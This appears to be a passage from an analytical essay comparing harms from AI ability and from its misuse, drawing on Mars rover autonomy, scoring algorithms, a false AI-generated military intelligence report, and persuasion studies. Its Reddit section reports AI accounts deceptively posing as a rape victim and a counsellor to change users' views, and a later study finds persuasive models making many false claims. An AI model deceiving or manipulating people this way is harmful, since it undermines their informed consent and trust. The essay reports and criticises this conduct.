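JPL reports that Claude used the same imagery and data as human planners and created the route without their input. But Anthropic's account implies that Claude had less information than a human planner, because it had not seen the pictures from the rover's ground-level cameras. Those pictures showed sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor more clearly than the satellite images did. The rover's human drivers used them to correct Claude's route, dividing it more finely at that point.

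Neither JPL nor Anthropic reports a comparison between the AI's routes and ones people would have planned. Both drives went safely, but two successes are weak evidence, because a planner whose routes failed one time in ten would still have an 81% chance of getting two in a row right. The software on board was also steering between the waypoints, so it could have made up for some weaknesses in the routes. The distances were not exceptional, since Perseverance had covered 411.7 metres in one day that June on a route planned by people.

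JPL's engineers estimate that Claude will halve the time it takes to plan a route. That is plausible, but the estimate comes from the website of the company that sells Claude. It would be fairly easy to test. People and Claude could plan routes over the same ground from the same images, and engineers could run both sets through the virtual rover and compare the slopes, the hazards and the hours of work, including the hours spent checking. Vandi Verma, the laboratory's chief engineer for robotic operations, wrote in *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World* (2026) that JPL was still "exploring" generative AI for route planning ten months after the drives.

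Claude is a general system, but in these drives it had the narrow job of proposing a route. A bad proposal would have had to get past the engineers, the virtual rover and the steering software on Mars before it did any damage. The result is good evidence for that arrangement, but little evidence of how safe Claude would be if it sent its commands to Mars directly.

### Steering between the waypoints

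AutoNav, the software that steers Perseverance, builds a height map of the ground ahead from pairs of pictures, much as a person judges depth with two eyes. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead* explains that AutoNav's planning program, ENav, plans a clear path up to 15 metres ahead. ENav accounts for the direction the rover is facing when it checks for clearance. According to JPL, this lets Perseverance cross much denser rock fields than Curiosity, which landed in 2012, and sometimes straddle a rock.

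Earlier rovers could avoid obstacles too, but slowly. Sojourner, in 1997, had to stop every 13 centimetres to assess the ground, and Spirit and Opportunity, which landed in 2004, stopped at least every half metre. Perseverance has faster cameras and an extra computer for processing images, so it can plan while it moves. In the summer of 2023 it crossed a boulder field half a kilometre wide in six days of driving. An engineer quoted in JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA’s Perseverance Do More Science on Mars* (2023) thought Curiosity would probably have needed 12 more days. Perseverance drove 759 metres to cover 520 metres in a straight line, largely because AutoNav steered around rocks that planners on Earth could not have seen in the satellite images.

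NASA often gives the share of Perseverance's driving that is autonomous as about 90%. Maimone and colleagues use that figure as well, but their breakdown of the distance driven up to 11 December 2025 is less simple:

| Driving mode | What the rover does | Share of distance |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid all | Maps the ground and steers around hazards | 75.3% |
| Guarded | Maps the ground and stops if a hazard is in the way | 0.6% |
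| Unguarded | Follows the path sent from Earth | 23.4% |

The higher figure probably includes stretches where the rover mapped the ground but still followed the path sent from Earth. That would fit the careful wording in *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars*, where Verma, Maimone and colleagues (2023) wrote that the team had used AutoNav to "evaluate" 88% of the distance in the first Martian year. If autonomous driving means the software was free to choose the path, the share is about three quarters.

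Even that is far above the figures for earlier rovers. Curiosity had done about 6.2% of its driving autonomously, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026), and Universe Today's *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone* gives about 5% for Spirit and Opportunity. On 11 October 2026 Perseverance reached 45.22 kilometres, breaking Opportunity's record for distance driven on another world. It took five and a half years, while Opportunity took almost 15. Software doesn't explain all of this difference, because Opportunity ran on solar power and Perseverance has a plutonium source.

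Human planners mark areas that AutoNav must keep out of and cap how far the rover may tilt. The original cap of 16 degrees was so cautious that AutoNav was useless for two months in spring 2024, when Perseverance reached steep, rocky ground. The team has since run thousands of simulations and raised the cap to 24 degrees.

The main weakness of a Mars rover's self-driving software is that it judges ground by shape, so it can mistake a smooth slope of loose sand for safe ground. Engineers measure the problem as *slip*, the share of the wheels' turning that fails to move the rover. If the wheels turn far enough to cover ten metres but the rover advances only four, slip is 60%. Spirit drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out, and nobody can go to Mars to pull a rover free. People also misjudge ground by its appearance. Perseverance's planners expected one hillside on the climb out of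 Jezero Crater to be easy because it looked like ground that rovers had crossed before. The wheels had very little grip there, and many drives ended early because the rover stops when slip exceeds a set limit. The planners eventually found a firmer way up, partly by driving across the slope and backwards.

*Learning to Drive on Mars* (Chiu, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes a program meant to fix this weakness. It learns from 45 kilometres of Perseverance's own driving which kinds of ground make the wheels slip. Given one patch of difficult ground and one of easy ground, it ranked them correctly about 87% of the time, compared with about 82% for the best existing method. Better software should reduce harm in this case, though the team has so far driven with it only on Earth, using a rover with the same wheels and suspension as Perseverance.

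### Two failures

NASA had let software run a spacecraft long before Perseverance. In May 1999, a program called Remote Agent temporarily controlled Deep Space 1, a probe for testing new technology. Engineers normally send a spacecraft a list of timed commands. This time they sent goals, and Remote Agent planned the steps, carried them out and checked the equipment for faults.

On the second day, Remote Agent failed to turn off the probe's engine when it should have. The cause was a *deadlock*, in which two parts of the program were each waiting for the other to act first. The fault depended on the exact timing of events and had never appeared in tests on the ground. Two years earlier, NASA researchers had found the same kind of error in another part of the program by using mathematical methods to search for sequences of events that could jam it.

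The deadlock did no lasting damage. Engineers noticed that the engine was still running, stopped the experiment and found the cause. Later that week they ran Remote Agent again, and it met its remaining goals. They could contain the failure because a probe in empty space can run its engine for some extra hours without hitting anything, and because the ordinary flight software could still take over.

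NASA built Ingenuity, a 1.8-kilogram helicopter that travelled to Mars with the Perseverance rover, for up to five test flights, and it made 72. It estimated its speed by tracking pebbles and other features on the ground with a downward-facing camera. On 18 January 2024 it flew over smooth ripples of sand that offered very little to track. NASA's investigators concluded that its speed estimate had most likely gone wrong and that it came down on a slope while still moving sideways. The impact snapped its rotor blades. It never flew again, although it stayed in contact with Perseverance until that November.

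Perseverance ran into the same problem ten months after the crash. It measures its movement by comparing successive pictures, a method that has worked 99.83% of the time. But one bland 75-metre stretch of ground caused 34 failures, 42% of the mission's total up to December 2025. The rover stopped on two drives. Engineers looked at the pictures, judged the ground firm, and let it continue as long as the method worked at least once every 20 metres. A rover that has lost track of its movement can stand still until people work out what to do, but a helicopter a few metres above the ground has to land within seconds, and a signal from Earth takes minutes to arrive even when Mars is at its closest.

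Less capable software would not have prevented either failure. Remote Agent needed fewer programming errors, and Ingenuity needed a way to navigate over plain sand. A less capable helicopter might have crashed before it reached the ripples.

Engineers can also plan for a fault they can't remove. Perseverance now works out its position at the end of some drives by matching its pictures to a satellite map, so it can drive farther without help. The calculation runs on a commercial processor not hardened against radiation, and Maimone and colleagues found at least 46 unreliable bits in its memory. The team blocked off the faulty areas and had the rover repeat the calculation, accepting a position only if two answers agree, normally to within about ten centimetres. In the first full test, in February 2026, one attempt failed and the next two matched.

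### Would the same approach work on Earth?

NASA lost some time and a helicopter that had long since served its purpose in the failures of 1999 and 2024, but nobody was hurt. The sociologist Janet Vertesi, who works with NASA's robotic spacecraft teams, thinks other industries could learn from this. She argues in The Space Review's *NASA’s Mars rovers could inspire a more ethical future for AI* that many ethical problems with AI disappear when organisations build teams of people and machines instead of trying to replace the people. She gives three reasons.

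Rovers extend what people can do by going where people can't and photographing infrared light that people can't see, but scientists still have to discuss the pictures and work out what they mean. Rovers need data about terrain, so their software raises no questions about surveillance, bias or exploitation. People who work with a machine every day also come to care for it. Vertesi saw engineers in tears when dust storms threatened Spirit and Opportunity. She accepts that some ethical concerns would remain even if companies gave up on replacing people.

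Her point about replacement holds best for work that people can't do or shouldn't have to, such as clearing mines or exploring the deep sea. It is weaker when software takes over work that people already do, such as planning a rover's route. Anthropic expects JPL's staff to use the time they save for more drives and more science, but they may not get to choose. Maimone and colleagues report that 25 people left the rover's robotic operations team between September 2024 and December 2025, which cut its size by about half, and that budget cuts allowed the team to replace only 40% of the loss. The reasons they give include layoffs, budget cuts and jobs elsewhere, but not AI. However, Verma already links the new planning tools to doing more "with fewer resources". Depending on the budget, the same tool can help a fully staffed team do more or make up for missing people in a smaller one.

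The condition about data is harder to meet on Earth. A robot in a mine or on the seabed records mostly rock, but a self-driving car records pedestrians, and software that reads mammograms or assesses loan applications needs data about people. Claude doesn't fully meet the condition even on Mars. One of Vertesi's complaints about generative AI is that companies train it on the work of writers and artists without their consent. That complaint applies to how Anthropic built Claude, even though the pictures it analysed for JPL showed only sand and rock.

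Caring for a machine is the least convincing of the three. Vertesi mentions soldiers who mourn broken drones, but a soldier can mourn a drone without caring about the people he used it against. Engineers who are fond of a system may also be slower to admit that it does harm.

Mars also has no bystanders, an advantage she doesn't discuss and one that may matter more than the others. If a bad route wrecks Perseverance, NASA loses its own rover, so it has a strong reason to check 500,000 variables before a drive of 210 metres. A carmaker's mistake can kill a pedestrian who never agreed to the risk, and when a lender's software wrongly rejects someone, the applicant suffers most of the harm. Organisations whose mistakes mainly hurt other people have less reason to check so carefully unless a law, a court or a regulator makes them.

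## Scoring people: serious harm from software that did not outperform anyone

Governments, hospitals and lenders use software to decide whom to check, help or refuse. The software gives each person a score, usually an estimate of the likelihood of a false benefit claim, an unpaid loan, a serious illness or something similar. Staff concentrate on the people with the highest scores. An office with a million applications can't examine them all with equal care, so it has to choose, and a score may be fairer than an official's hunch. But a fault in the scoring affects everyone the office scores, and the people it hurts may not know they have a score.

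These systems are the strongest evidence that ethical harm is the main danger of AI, because some of them have contributed to great damage without being especially good at their task.

### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

The Dutch government pays a large part of working parents' childcare costs. The tax administration's benefits office pays in advance, based on parents' expected income and childcare use, and settles the account later. Advance payments help families with few savings but make overpayment common. In 2013 the Dutch press reported that criminals had brought Bulgarians to the Netherlands to claim benefits they were not entitled to. Politicians demanded stricter checks, and that year the office began to use a risk-classification model.

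Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) and a 2020 investigation by the Dutch Data Protection Authority describe how the model worked:

1. It learned from past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect.
2. It scored applications on a list of indicators. Until 2018, one of them was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. A low income could also raise the score.
3. The applications with the highest scores went to an official for a manual check, and the office could suspend payments in the meantime.
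4. The official could see that an application had a high score, but not why.

An official who doesn't know the reason for a warning can't judge whether it's a good reason. She can only search the file until she finds something wrong, and in a file full of contracts, invoices and bank statements, she often will. The parent is even worse off, because he has to answer a suspicion that nobody can explain to him.

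Nationality should not have been on the list, because a foreign parent who lives lawfully in the Netherlands can have the same right to the benefit as a Dutch parent. The Data Protection Authority concluded that the office's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax administration €2.75 million.

Once an official had found a fault, the office often demanded the whole year's benefit back. Suppose a family received €12,000 and should have added €1,500 of its own. If it paid only €1,300, the office could reclaim the full €12,000 because of the missing €200. Over several years such debts reached tens of thousands of euros. In many large cases the office also presumed that parents had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and then refused them an ordinary payment plan. It could recover the money by withholding their other benefits, and parents lost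 homes, jobs and marriages.

In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), which found that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The government resigned the following month. By 2025 roughly 70,000 parents had applied to be assessed as victims, and the authorities had recognised more than 40,000. Each recognised parent receives at least €30,000, which comes to €1.2 billion for 40,000 people, before any payment for larger losses. Their children receive between €2,000 and €10,000, depending on age.

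### How much of the damage did the model do?

The algorithm was only part of the Dutch scandal, although people often blame it for the whole. The model selected some of the families, partly by a discriminatory test, and the officials who handled them could not see the reasons. The repayment rule did not come from the model, and officials also found victims without using it. In one of the best-known cases, in 2014, they stopped the benefits of about 300 families because they suspected the childminding agency that all of them used.

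The harsh rule was older than the model as well. The office read the law as all or nothing, and the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, accepted that reading until October 2019. The tax administration also kept a separate blacklist of more than 270,000 people suspected of fraud. Staff entered the names into a database, without any learning software. The official count of victims includes everyone the office treated unjustly, so we can't tell from it how many of them the model selected.

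One way to divide the responsibility is to imagine changing one cause at a time. If the tax office had replaced the model with a lottery, it would still have ruined families over small mistakes, though fewer of them would have been foreign or poor. If parliament had limited repayment to the amount actually overpaid, the model would still have subjected foreign parents to unfair checks, but most of the resulting debts would have been small. The law and the tax office therefore explain how large the harm was, and the model partly explains who suffered it.

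There is no evidence that the model recognised wrong claims better than an experienced official could. It did outperform people in speed and scale, since no team could have compared every application with thousands of old ones.

More accurate software would have reduced the harm to parents who had made no mistake, because the office would have suspected fewer of them. But many victims had made a mistake, such as leaving out a signature or paying slightly too little. Software that detected every mistake would have increased the harm to this group, because it would have found all of these parents and the unjust repayment rule would have ruined them.

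### When spending stands in for illness

The Dutch model used a characteristic it should not have used. A program can also treat people unequally without using race or nationality, if its designers choose the wrong thing for it to predict.

The best-known example comes from American hospitals, many of which run programmes that give very sick patients extra nurses, help with appointments and closer follow-up. Places are limited, so hospitals buy software to find the patients who need them most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, audited one widely used product with the records of about 43,500 white and 6,100 Black patients at a large teaching hospital.

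The product predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year. Cost was a *proxy* for illness, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. It was a reasonable-looking choice because sick people generally cost more and insurers record every bill. But Black patients cost on average about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. They had less access to care, and some had good reason to distrust doctors, so the software counted their lower spending as better health.

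Patients in the top 3% of scores qualified automatically for the programme. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same help.

To measure the effect on who was selected, the researchers ran a simulation in which they repeatedly replaced a relatively healthy white patient just above the threshold with a sicker Black patient just below it, until the two patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

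The second figure comes from a simulation in which the gap has disappeared. In a separate test, the researchers trained new programs on the same records to predict different things. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top group when a program predicted cost and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic illnesses. Changing only the target produced a large improvement, but a much smaller one than in the simulation.

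The researchers also took the problem to the manufacturer, which confirmed it in national data on 3.7 million patients. Together they tried having the software predict a combination of health and cost, and the excess illness among Black patients at a given score fell by 84%. The fault was therefore fairly easy to repair once found. Finding it required access to the scores, bills and medical records together, which outsiders rarely get.

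Greater accuracy would have helped only if the hospital software had been predicting illness rather than cost. It was already about equally good at predicting the costs of Black and white patients. Even perfect cost predictions would have passed over sick people whose bills were low, so improving them would have made the software more convincing but no fairer. The unequal errors in chest X-ray programs, by contrast, came from a failure at the stated task.

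### Amsterdam tries to build a fair model

After the Dutch benefits scandal, Amsterdam had good reason to be careful with software of this kind, and it wanted to know whether being careful was enough. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025), an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, describes what happened.

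The city's program, Smart Check, examined applications for welfare and flagged those that seemed to need an investigation. It was meant to find more of the faulty applications while putting fewer people under suspicion. The city built in several safeguards:

- The program used 15 characteristics, such as earlier benefit claims and the applicant's assets. The designers left out nationality, gender and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes.
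- They chose a type of model that shows how much each characteristic adds to a score, so staff could see why it had flagged someone.
- A flag led to an investigation by a person. The program could not refuse an application.
- The city tested for bias, paid outside consultants to review the work, and asked for advice from a council that represents people on benefits.

The council opposed the project because its members objected to treating applicants as suspects at all. Greater accuracy would not address that objection.

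In the first tests, Smart Check wrongly flagged people of foreign nationality or background more often than others, even though it did not use the forbidden characteristics. It had been trained on about 3,400 past investigations, and people had chosen whom to investigate. If investigators look harder at one group, they find more of its mistakes, and a program trained on their files will learn that this group makes more mistakes. The team gave some cases in the training data more weight and others less, and the difference between the groups shrank.

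The team also had to decide what counts as fair, and reasonable measures of fairness can conflict. Suppose two groups have 1,000 applicants each, and that 100 people in the first and 200 in the second have made a mistake. A program catches half of the mistakes in each group and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. An innocent applicant then runs the same risk of being flagged in either group. But in the first group 90 of the 140 people flagged did nothing wrong (64%), compared with 80 of 180 in the second (44%). An investigator would waste her time, and upset innocent people, more often with the first group. Unless the program is perfect or both groups make mistakes equally often, it can't equalise all three of the catch rate, the risk to the innocent and the share of wrong flags, so someone has to choose between them, however much data there is.

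In 2023 the city tried Smart Check on about 1,600 real applications. The program flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at picking the applications that needed investigation. Its bias had also returned in the opposite direction, and it now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. The correction had worked on the old files but not on the new applicants, a problem similar to that of the threshold in Google's breast-screening program. Chance may explain some of the reversal, because 1,600 applications leave few wrong flags in each group. Still, the pilot failed to show that the program was either better or fair, and the city had set out to show both. The responsible alderman, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the project that November, after the city had spent about half a million euros.

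Supporters of scoring can fairly point out that Amsterdam went back to caseworkers, who also have prejudices, and that nobody can inspect the weight a caseworker gives to a surname or an address. Smart Check's failure shows only that the software was no improvement on the caseworkers, not that they were fair.

A more accurate program would have reduced the harm here, since it would have sent fewer innocent people to an investigator. The city did very little harm because it ran a limited pilot, compared the results with those of its own staff, and stopped when the program did poorly. The Dutch tax administration used a worse model, or at least a less carefully built one, for years.

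### A false report about a Chinese ship

Each error in the benefits office or the hospital affected one family or one patient. A similar error can have much larger consequences if it reaches people who command an army.

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated in the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to intercept the ship.

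The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* retells CNN's account of how the report came about. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot details from the ship's manifest, other public information and classified signals intelligence. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear components. The analyst then used AI again to turn this finding into an intelligence report, and sent it out. Armed troops were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials re-examined the intelligence, discovered how the analyst had produced it, and called off the operation.

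CNN's story relies on unnamed sources. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) cites four, and in Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* only two describe the armed boarding party. One source called the intelligence report "entirely false", but Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* notes that CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. CNN also could not determine whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The Pentagon and the Hawaii command where the underlying intelligence originated did not respond to CNN's questions. The account is detailed and plausible, but nobody has confirmed it on the record.

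Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked the inspectors general of the military and intelligence agencies to investigate the ship incident and a second case. In the second case, an AI targeting platform reportedly relied on outdated geographical data during a strike in Minab, Iran. The senators also rely on press reports, so their letter adds no independent evidence about either event.

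A chatbot that identified the cargo correctly would have prevented the alarm over the ship, so part of the trouble was too little ability. But the software probably did work faster than the analyst, and that made matters worse. Officials told CNN that AI puts analysts under pressure to produce reports faster, and one source, quoted by Outlook India, said that it "allows you to get to a bad idea faster". The second use of AI also mattered because, as Ynet points out, commanders are accustomed to trusting documents in the standard format of an intelligence report. A chatbot that wrote badly might have left the analyst with rough notes, which people are more likely to question.

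If the reports about Minab are right, the case shows a limit to what better software can do. A platform may analyse its map perfectly and still direct a strike at the wrong place if the map is old. Someone has to update the map, or the platform needs a way to detect outdated information.

CNN used the ship to illustrate the danger of people making grave decisions based on false AI output, which it presented as more immediate than AI escaping human control. That contrast supports the claim that ethical harm comes first, and the incident resembles the hypothetical stupid program in charge of nuclear missiles that Richards and colleagues describe. But the incident also weakens a common reason for ranking present harms above future ones, that present harms are limited. A clash between two nuclear powers would not have been limited, even if an ordinary mistake about a ship's cargo had caused it.

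### Malfunction belongs to neither side

Software malfunctions don't fit neatly into either view of the main risk. A malfunction is a lack of ability, whereas people who fear being outperformed worry about too much of it. Nor can malfunctions always be blamed on unfair, careless or dishonest use, because software can fail even when everyone involved behaves well. The engineers of the Deep Space 1 probe tested their program carefully and treated nobody unfairly, but it still jammed.

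Sánchez reviews a program that hospitals were already using to score patients by their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers tested it independently, its *area under the curve* was 0.63. If you take one patient who develops sepsis and one who doesn't, the program gives the higher score to the patient who develops sepsis 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Its risk estimates had also become less accurate over time, and nobody had noticed during routine use.

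Some of this harm could also be called ethical. The hospitals that relied on the sepsis program without checking it were probably careless. The tax office's use of nationality was worse than careless, and the analyst who passed on the chatbot's answer apparently failed to verify it. But harm can also occur when people have taken every reasonable precaution. A good mammography program with a good radiologist still misses some cancers, and it would be odd to call each miss an ethical failure. Counting every error as misconduct would also make it impossible to test the claim that the main risk is ethical harm.

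Treating malfunction as a third source of harm avoids this. It also changes what we should expect from better software. More accurate software makes fewer errors per decision, but people give it more decisions to make. Suppose an intelligence agency uses a chatbot for 100 reports a year and 10 of them are wrong. If a better chatbot gets only 1% wrong, the agency may use it for 10,000 reports and have 100 false ones to catch. It may also catch a smaller share of them, since several of CNN's sources thought that younger analysts already trusted AI too readily.

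The number of decisions is growing, and the rules have not kept up. According to The Indian Express, the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy calls for giving three million military and civilian staff direct access to advanced AI tools, at every level of classification. Officials told CNN that no single set of guidelines governs how the military and intelligence agencies use these tools. One source said there was "no real guidance" on how keeping a person involved in AI-assisted targeting would prevent civilian deaths or friendly fire.

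Malfunctions also need their own remedies, because a ban on using nationality would not have corrected the chatbot's mistake about the cargo, and restricting access to powerful models would not have fixed the sepsis program. Independent testing before and during use, a record of which conclusions came from a machine, and rechecking the original evidence before anyone takes an irreversible step would help. Officials rechecked the evidence about the Chinese ship when the aircraft were already in the air.

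## Persuasion: when doing better than people is itself the ethical problem

In CNN's account of the Chinese ship, a chatbot got the facts wrong but wrote well enough for its mistake to circulate as an intelligence report. Convincing writing can also do harm when the software works correctly. A program that is good at changing minds is useful to anyone who wants to deceive people, and it becomes more useful to them as it improves.

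### How researchers measure persuasion

Most experiments measure a change in stated opinion. Participants rate how strongly they agree with a political position on a scale from 0 to 100, talk to a persuader, and rate it again. Answers can drift without any persuasion, so a control group has no persuasive conversation. If the group that talked to the persuader ends at an average of 60 and a similar control group at 50, the persuader's effect is 10 points. An average effect of this size can come from small changes in everyone or large changes in a few people.

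People can change a rating without giving anything up, so some experiments measure behaviour instead, such as how much real money people give to charity. With either measure, a control group shows only whether AI persuades people at all. To find out whether it outperforms people, researchers also need human persuaders who argue for the same things to similar audiences.

### A secret experiment on Reddit

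Almost four million people belong to r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where members post opinions and invite others to argue against them. If a reply changes a member's mind, she awards it a "delta". From November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers ran AI accounts that argued with members, who didn't know they were part of an experiment.

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' unsigned draft, describes how this worked. Software selected posts that needed no knowledge of events after 2023 and randomly assigned each to one of three kinds of reply. For a generic reply, the models were given only the post. For a personalised one, another model first guessed the member's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. For each reply, the software generated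 16 drafts and chose one through a knockout tournament. A researcher then checked it for harmful content before it was posted.

In *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025) report that the AI accounts also posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

Personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, generic replies 17%, and replies from the specially trained model 9%. Ordinary members' replies earned one about 3% of the time. These figures are the basis for the draft's claim that AI was three to six times as persuasive as people. The personalised and generic results are too close to tell apart, so there is no clear evidence that profiling, the most intrusive part of the method, made replies more persuasive.

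The comparison behind the sixfold advantage is weak because each AI reply was the best of 16 candidates, while the human figure includes every comment, however hasty. The draft paper partly addresses this by comparing the AI with members who had already earned many deltas, and the personalised replies still did better than 98% of them. But the AI could invent a traumatic past, which honest members could not do, so the experiment can't separate skilled argument from the sympathy or authority that a false identity brings.

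The researchers also excluded more than half their data. They commented on 1,061 posts but discarded those that were later deleted, leaving 478. If members who were unimpressed by the replies deleted their posts more often, the remaining posts would make AI look more persuasive than it was. The Decoder reports that the AI accounts received 137 deltas in all. Even if each came from a different post, the success rate across all 1,061 posts would be 13%, which is lower than the best results in the draft but still well above 3%.

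Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, add that the researchers did not control for bots, so some of the accounts they persuaded may also have been AI. Members also award deltas publicly, and nobody checked whether they still held their new views a week later. The experiment makes it plausible that AI can out-argue typical forum members, but its estimate of the advantage isn't reliable.

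### How the moderators, Reddit and the university responded

The moderators learned of the experiment from the researchers after it was over, and told the forum's members on 26 April 2025. They said they would have refused permission because the forum bans undisclosed AI. They complained to the university and asked it to apologise and to advise against publication. The ethics committee had originally authorised arguments based on values, but the moderators reported that the researchers had switched to personalised ones without consulting the committee again.

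The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication, arguing that the risks were minimal and the findings important. Within days the researchers decided not to publish. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the ethics committee had given them non-binding advice to tell participants as much as possible and to obey the platform's rules. The article also quotes the profiling model's instructions, which falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

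Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The researchers apologised and, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, permanently stopped using the data.

The experiment also damaged the forum as a whole. The forum exists to help people change their minds, so it depends more than most on members trusting that they are talking to people. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asks whether members will still have that trust, and whether the forum can do its job if they don't.

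### What makes AI persuasive

Experiments on people who agreed to take part give better evidence. The largest is reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults each discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. The models argued for assigned positions on 707 issues, and the researchers assessed 466,769 of the models' claims using software they had checked against professional fact-checkers.

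Bigger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Other methods made more difference:

- *Further training.* Developers refine a model after its first, largest stage of training. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be equal in size but refined differently, were 3.5 points apart.
- *Choosing the best reply.* The researchers trained a program to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change a participant's mind most. Using its choices added 2.3 points to freely available models. It made a small one about as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o.
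- *Arguing with facts.* Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Storytelling and appeals to the participant's own moral values worked less well.

In this study, personalisation added only about 0.4 points, which fits the Zurich result. Making many factual claims increased a model's persuasiveness far more, though fears about AI persuasion often centre on messages tailored to each voter.

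Many of those claims were false. Overall, the fact-checking software rated 81% of claims as accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to argue with facts, its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a model using the most persuasive combination of methods would move opinions by 15.9 points and make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. That is between six and seven false claims, compared with about one in the average condition.

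The falsehoods don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more convincing. Inaccuracy looks more like a side effect of making many claims, so an AI could perhaps be both persuasive and truthful if its developers worked at it.

### AI against expert persuaders

Research in 2025 studied AI without human opponents, so it left open whether AI could beat people who are good at arguing. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested this in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (2026), using 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The paper is a preprint and has not yet been peer reviewed by a journal. Participants agreed to take part in research, but the researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

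The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for coaching. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see which of their own conversations had worked, and look up what the AI would have written at any point.

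| Persuader | Change in opinion compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

The apparent gain from coaching could be due to chance. In the first two experiments, no human persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

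The AI won mainly through speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per message and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and tied with the coached debaters. The test therefore gives no evidence that the AI's individual messages were better argued.

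The rules may have exaggerated the gap a little. Nobody could paste in text, so debaters had to compose every message on the spot, whereas a real campaign would have answers ready. The conversations were also written exchanges between strangers, and a friend or a doctor might be more persuasive than either a debater or an AI.

To test behaviour, the researchers gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. They hired 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. People who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than the control group, and people who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. Hackenburg and colleagues announced in June that AI was nearly three times as effective, but by these figures it was slightly more than three times as effective. The ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could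 plausibly be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, but the AI's lead over them is unlikely to be due to chance.

These effects faded. In a follow-up survey, most of it about ten months after the conversations, AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which can't be distinguished from zero. When participants in the donation experiment received another £1 after four and a half months, the researchers found no remaining effect from either the AI or the canvassers.

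### Would less able software do less harm?

Researchers studying persuasion have come close to running the imaginary test in which the software gets worse while everything else stays the same. Slowing the AI down and shortening its messages reduced its persuasive effect by 4.2 points. If someone used the same AI to spread a lie, slower and shorter messages would presumably convince fewer people.

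Deceiving people with AI is misuse, and so an ethical harm, but the harm also grows as the software gets better at persuasion. Unethical use and superior ability together explain this harm, although they are rival explanations in the argument that ethical harm is the main danger. Someone who worries most about manipulation therefore has good reason to worry about how persuasive the next model will be.

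However, a model that made fewer factual errors would leave people better informed, even if it changed just as many minds. This matters because people can't be relied on to notice mistakes. In the 2026 experiments, the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether participants thought their partner had made things up.

A defender of the argument could reply that persuasion is not wrong in itself. Doctors persuade patients to stop smoking, and Save the Children pays for persuasion to help children. On Reddit, the researchers lied about who was speaking and experimented on people without their consent. They would have wronged those people even if the AI had persuaded no one.

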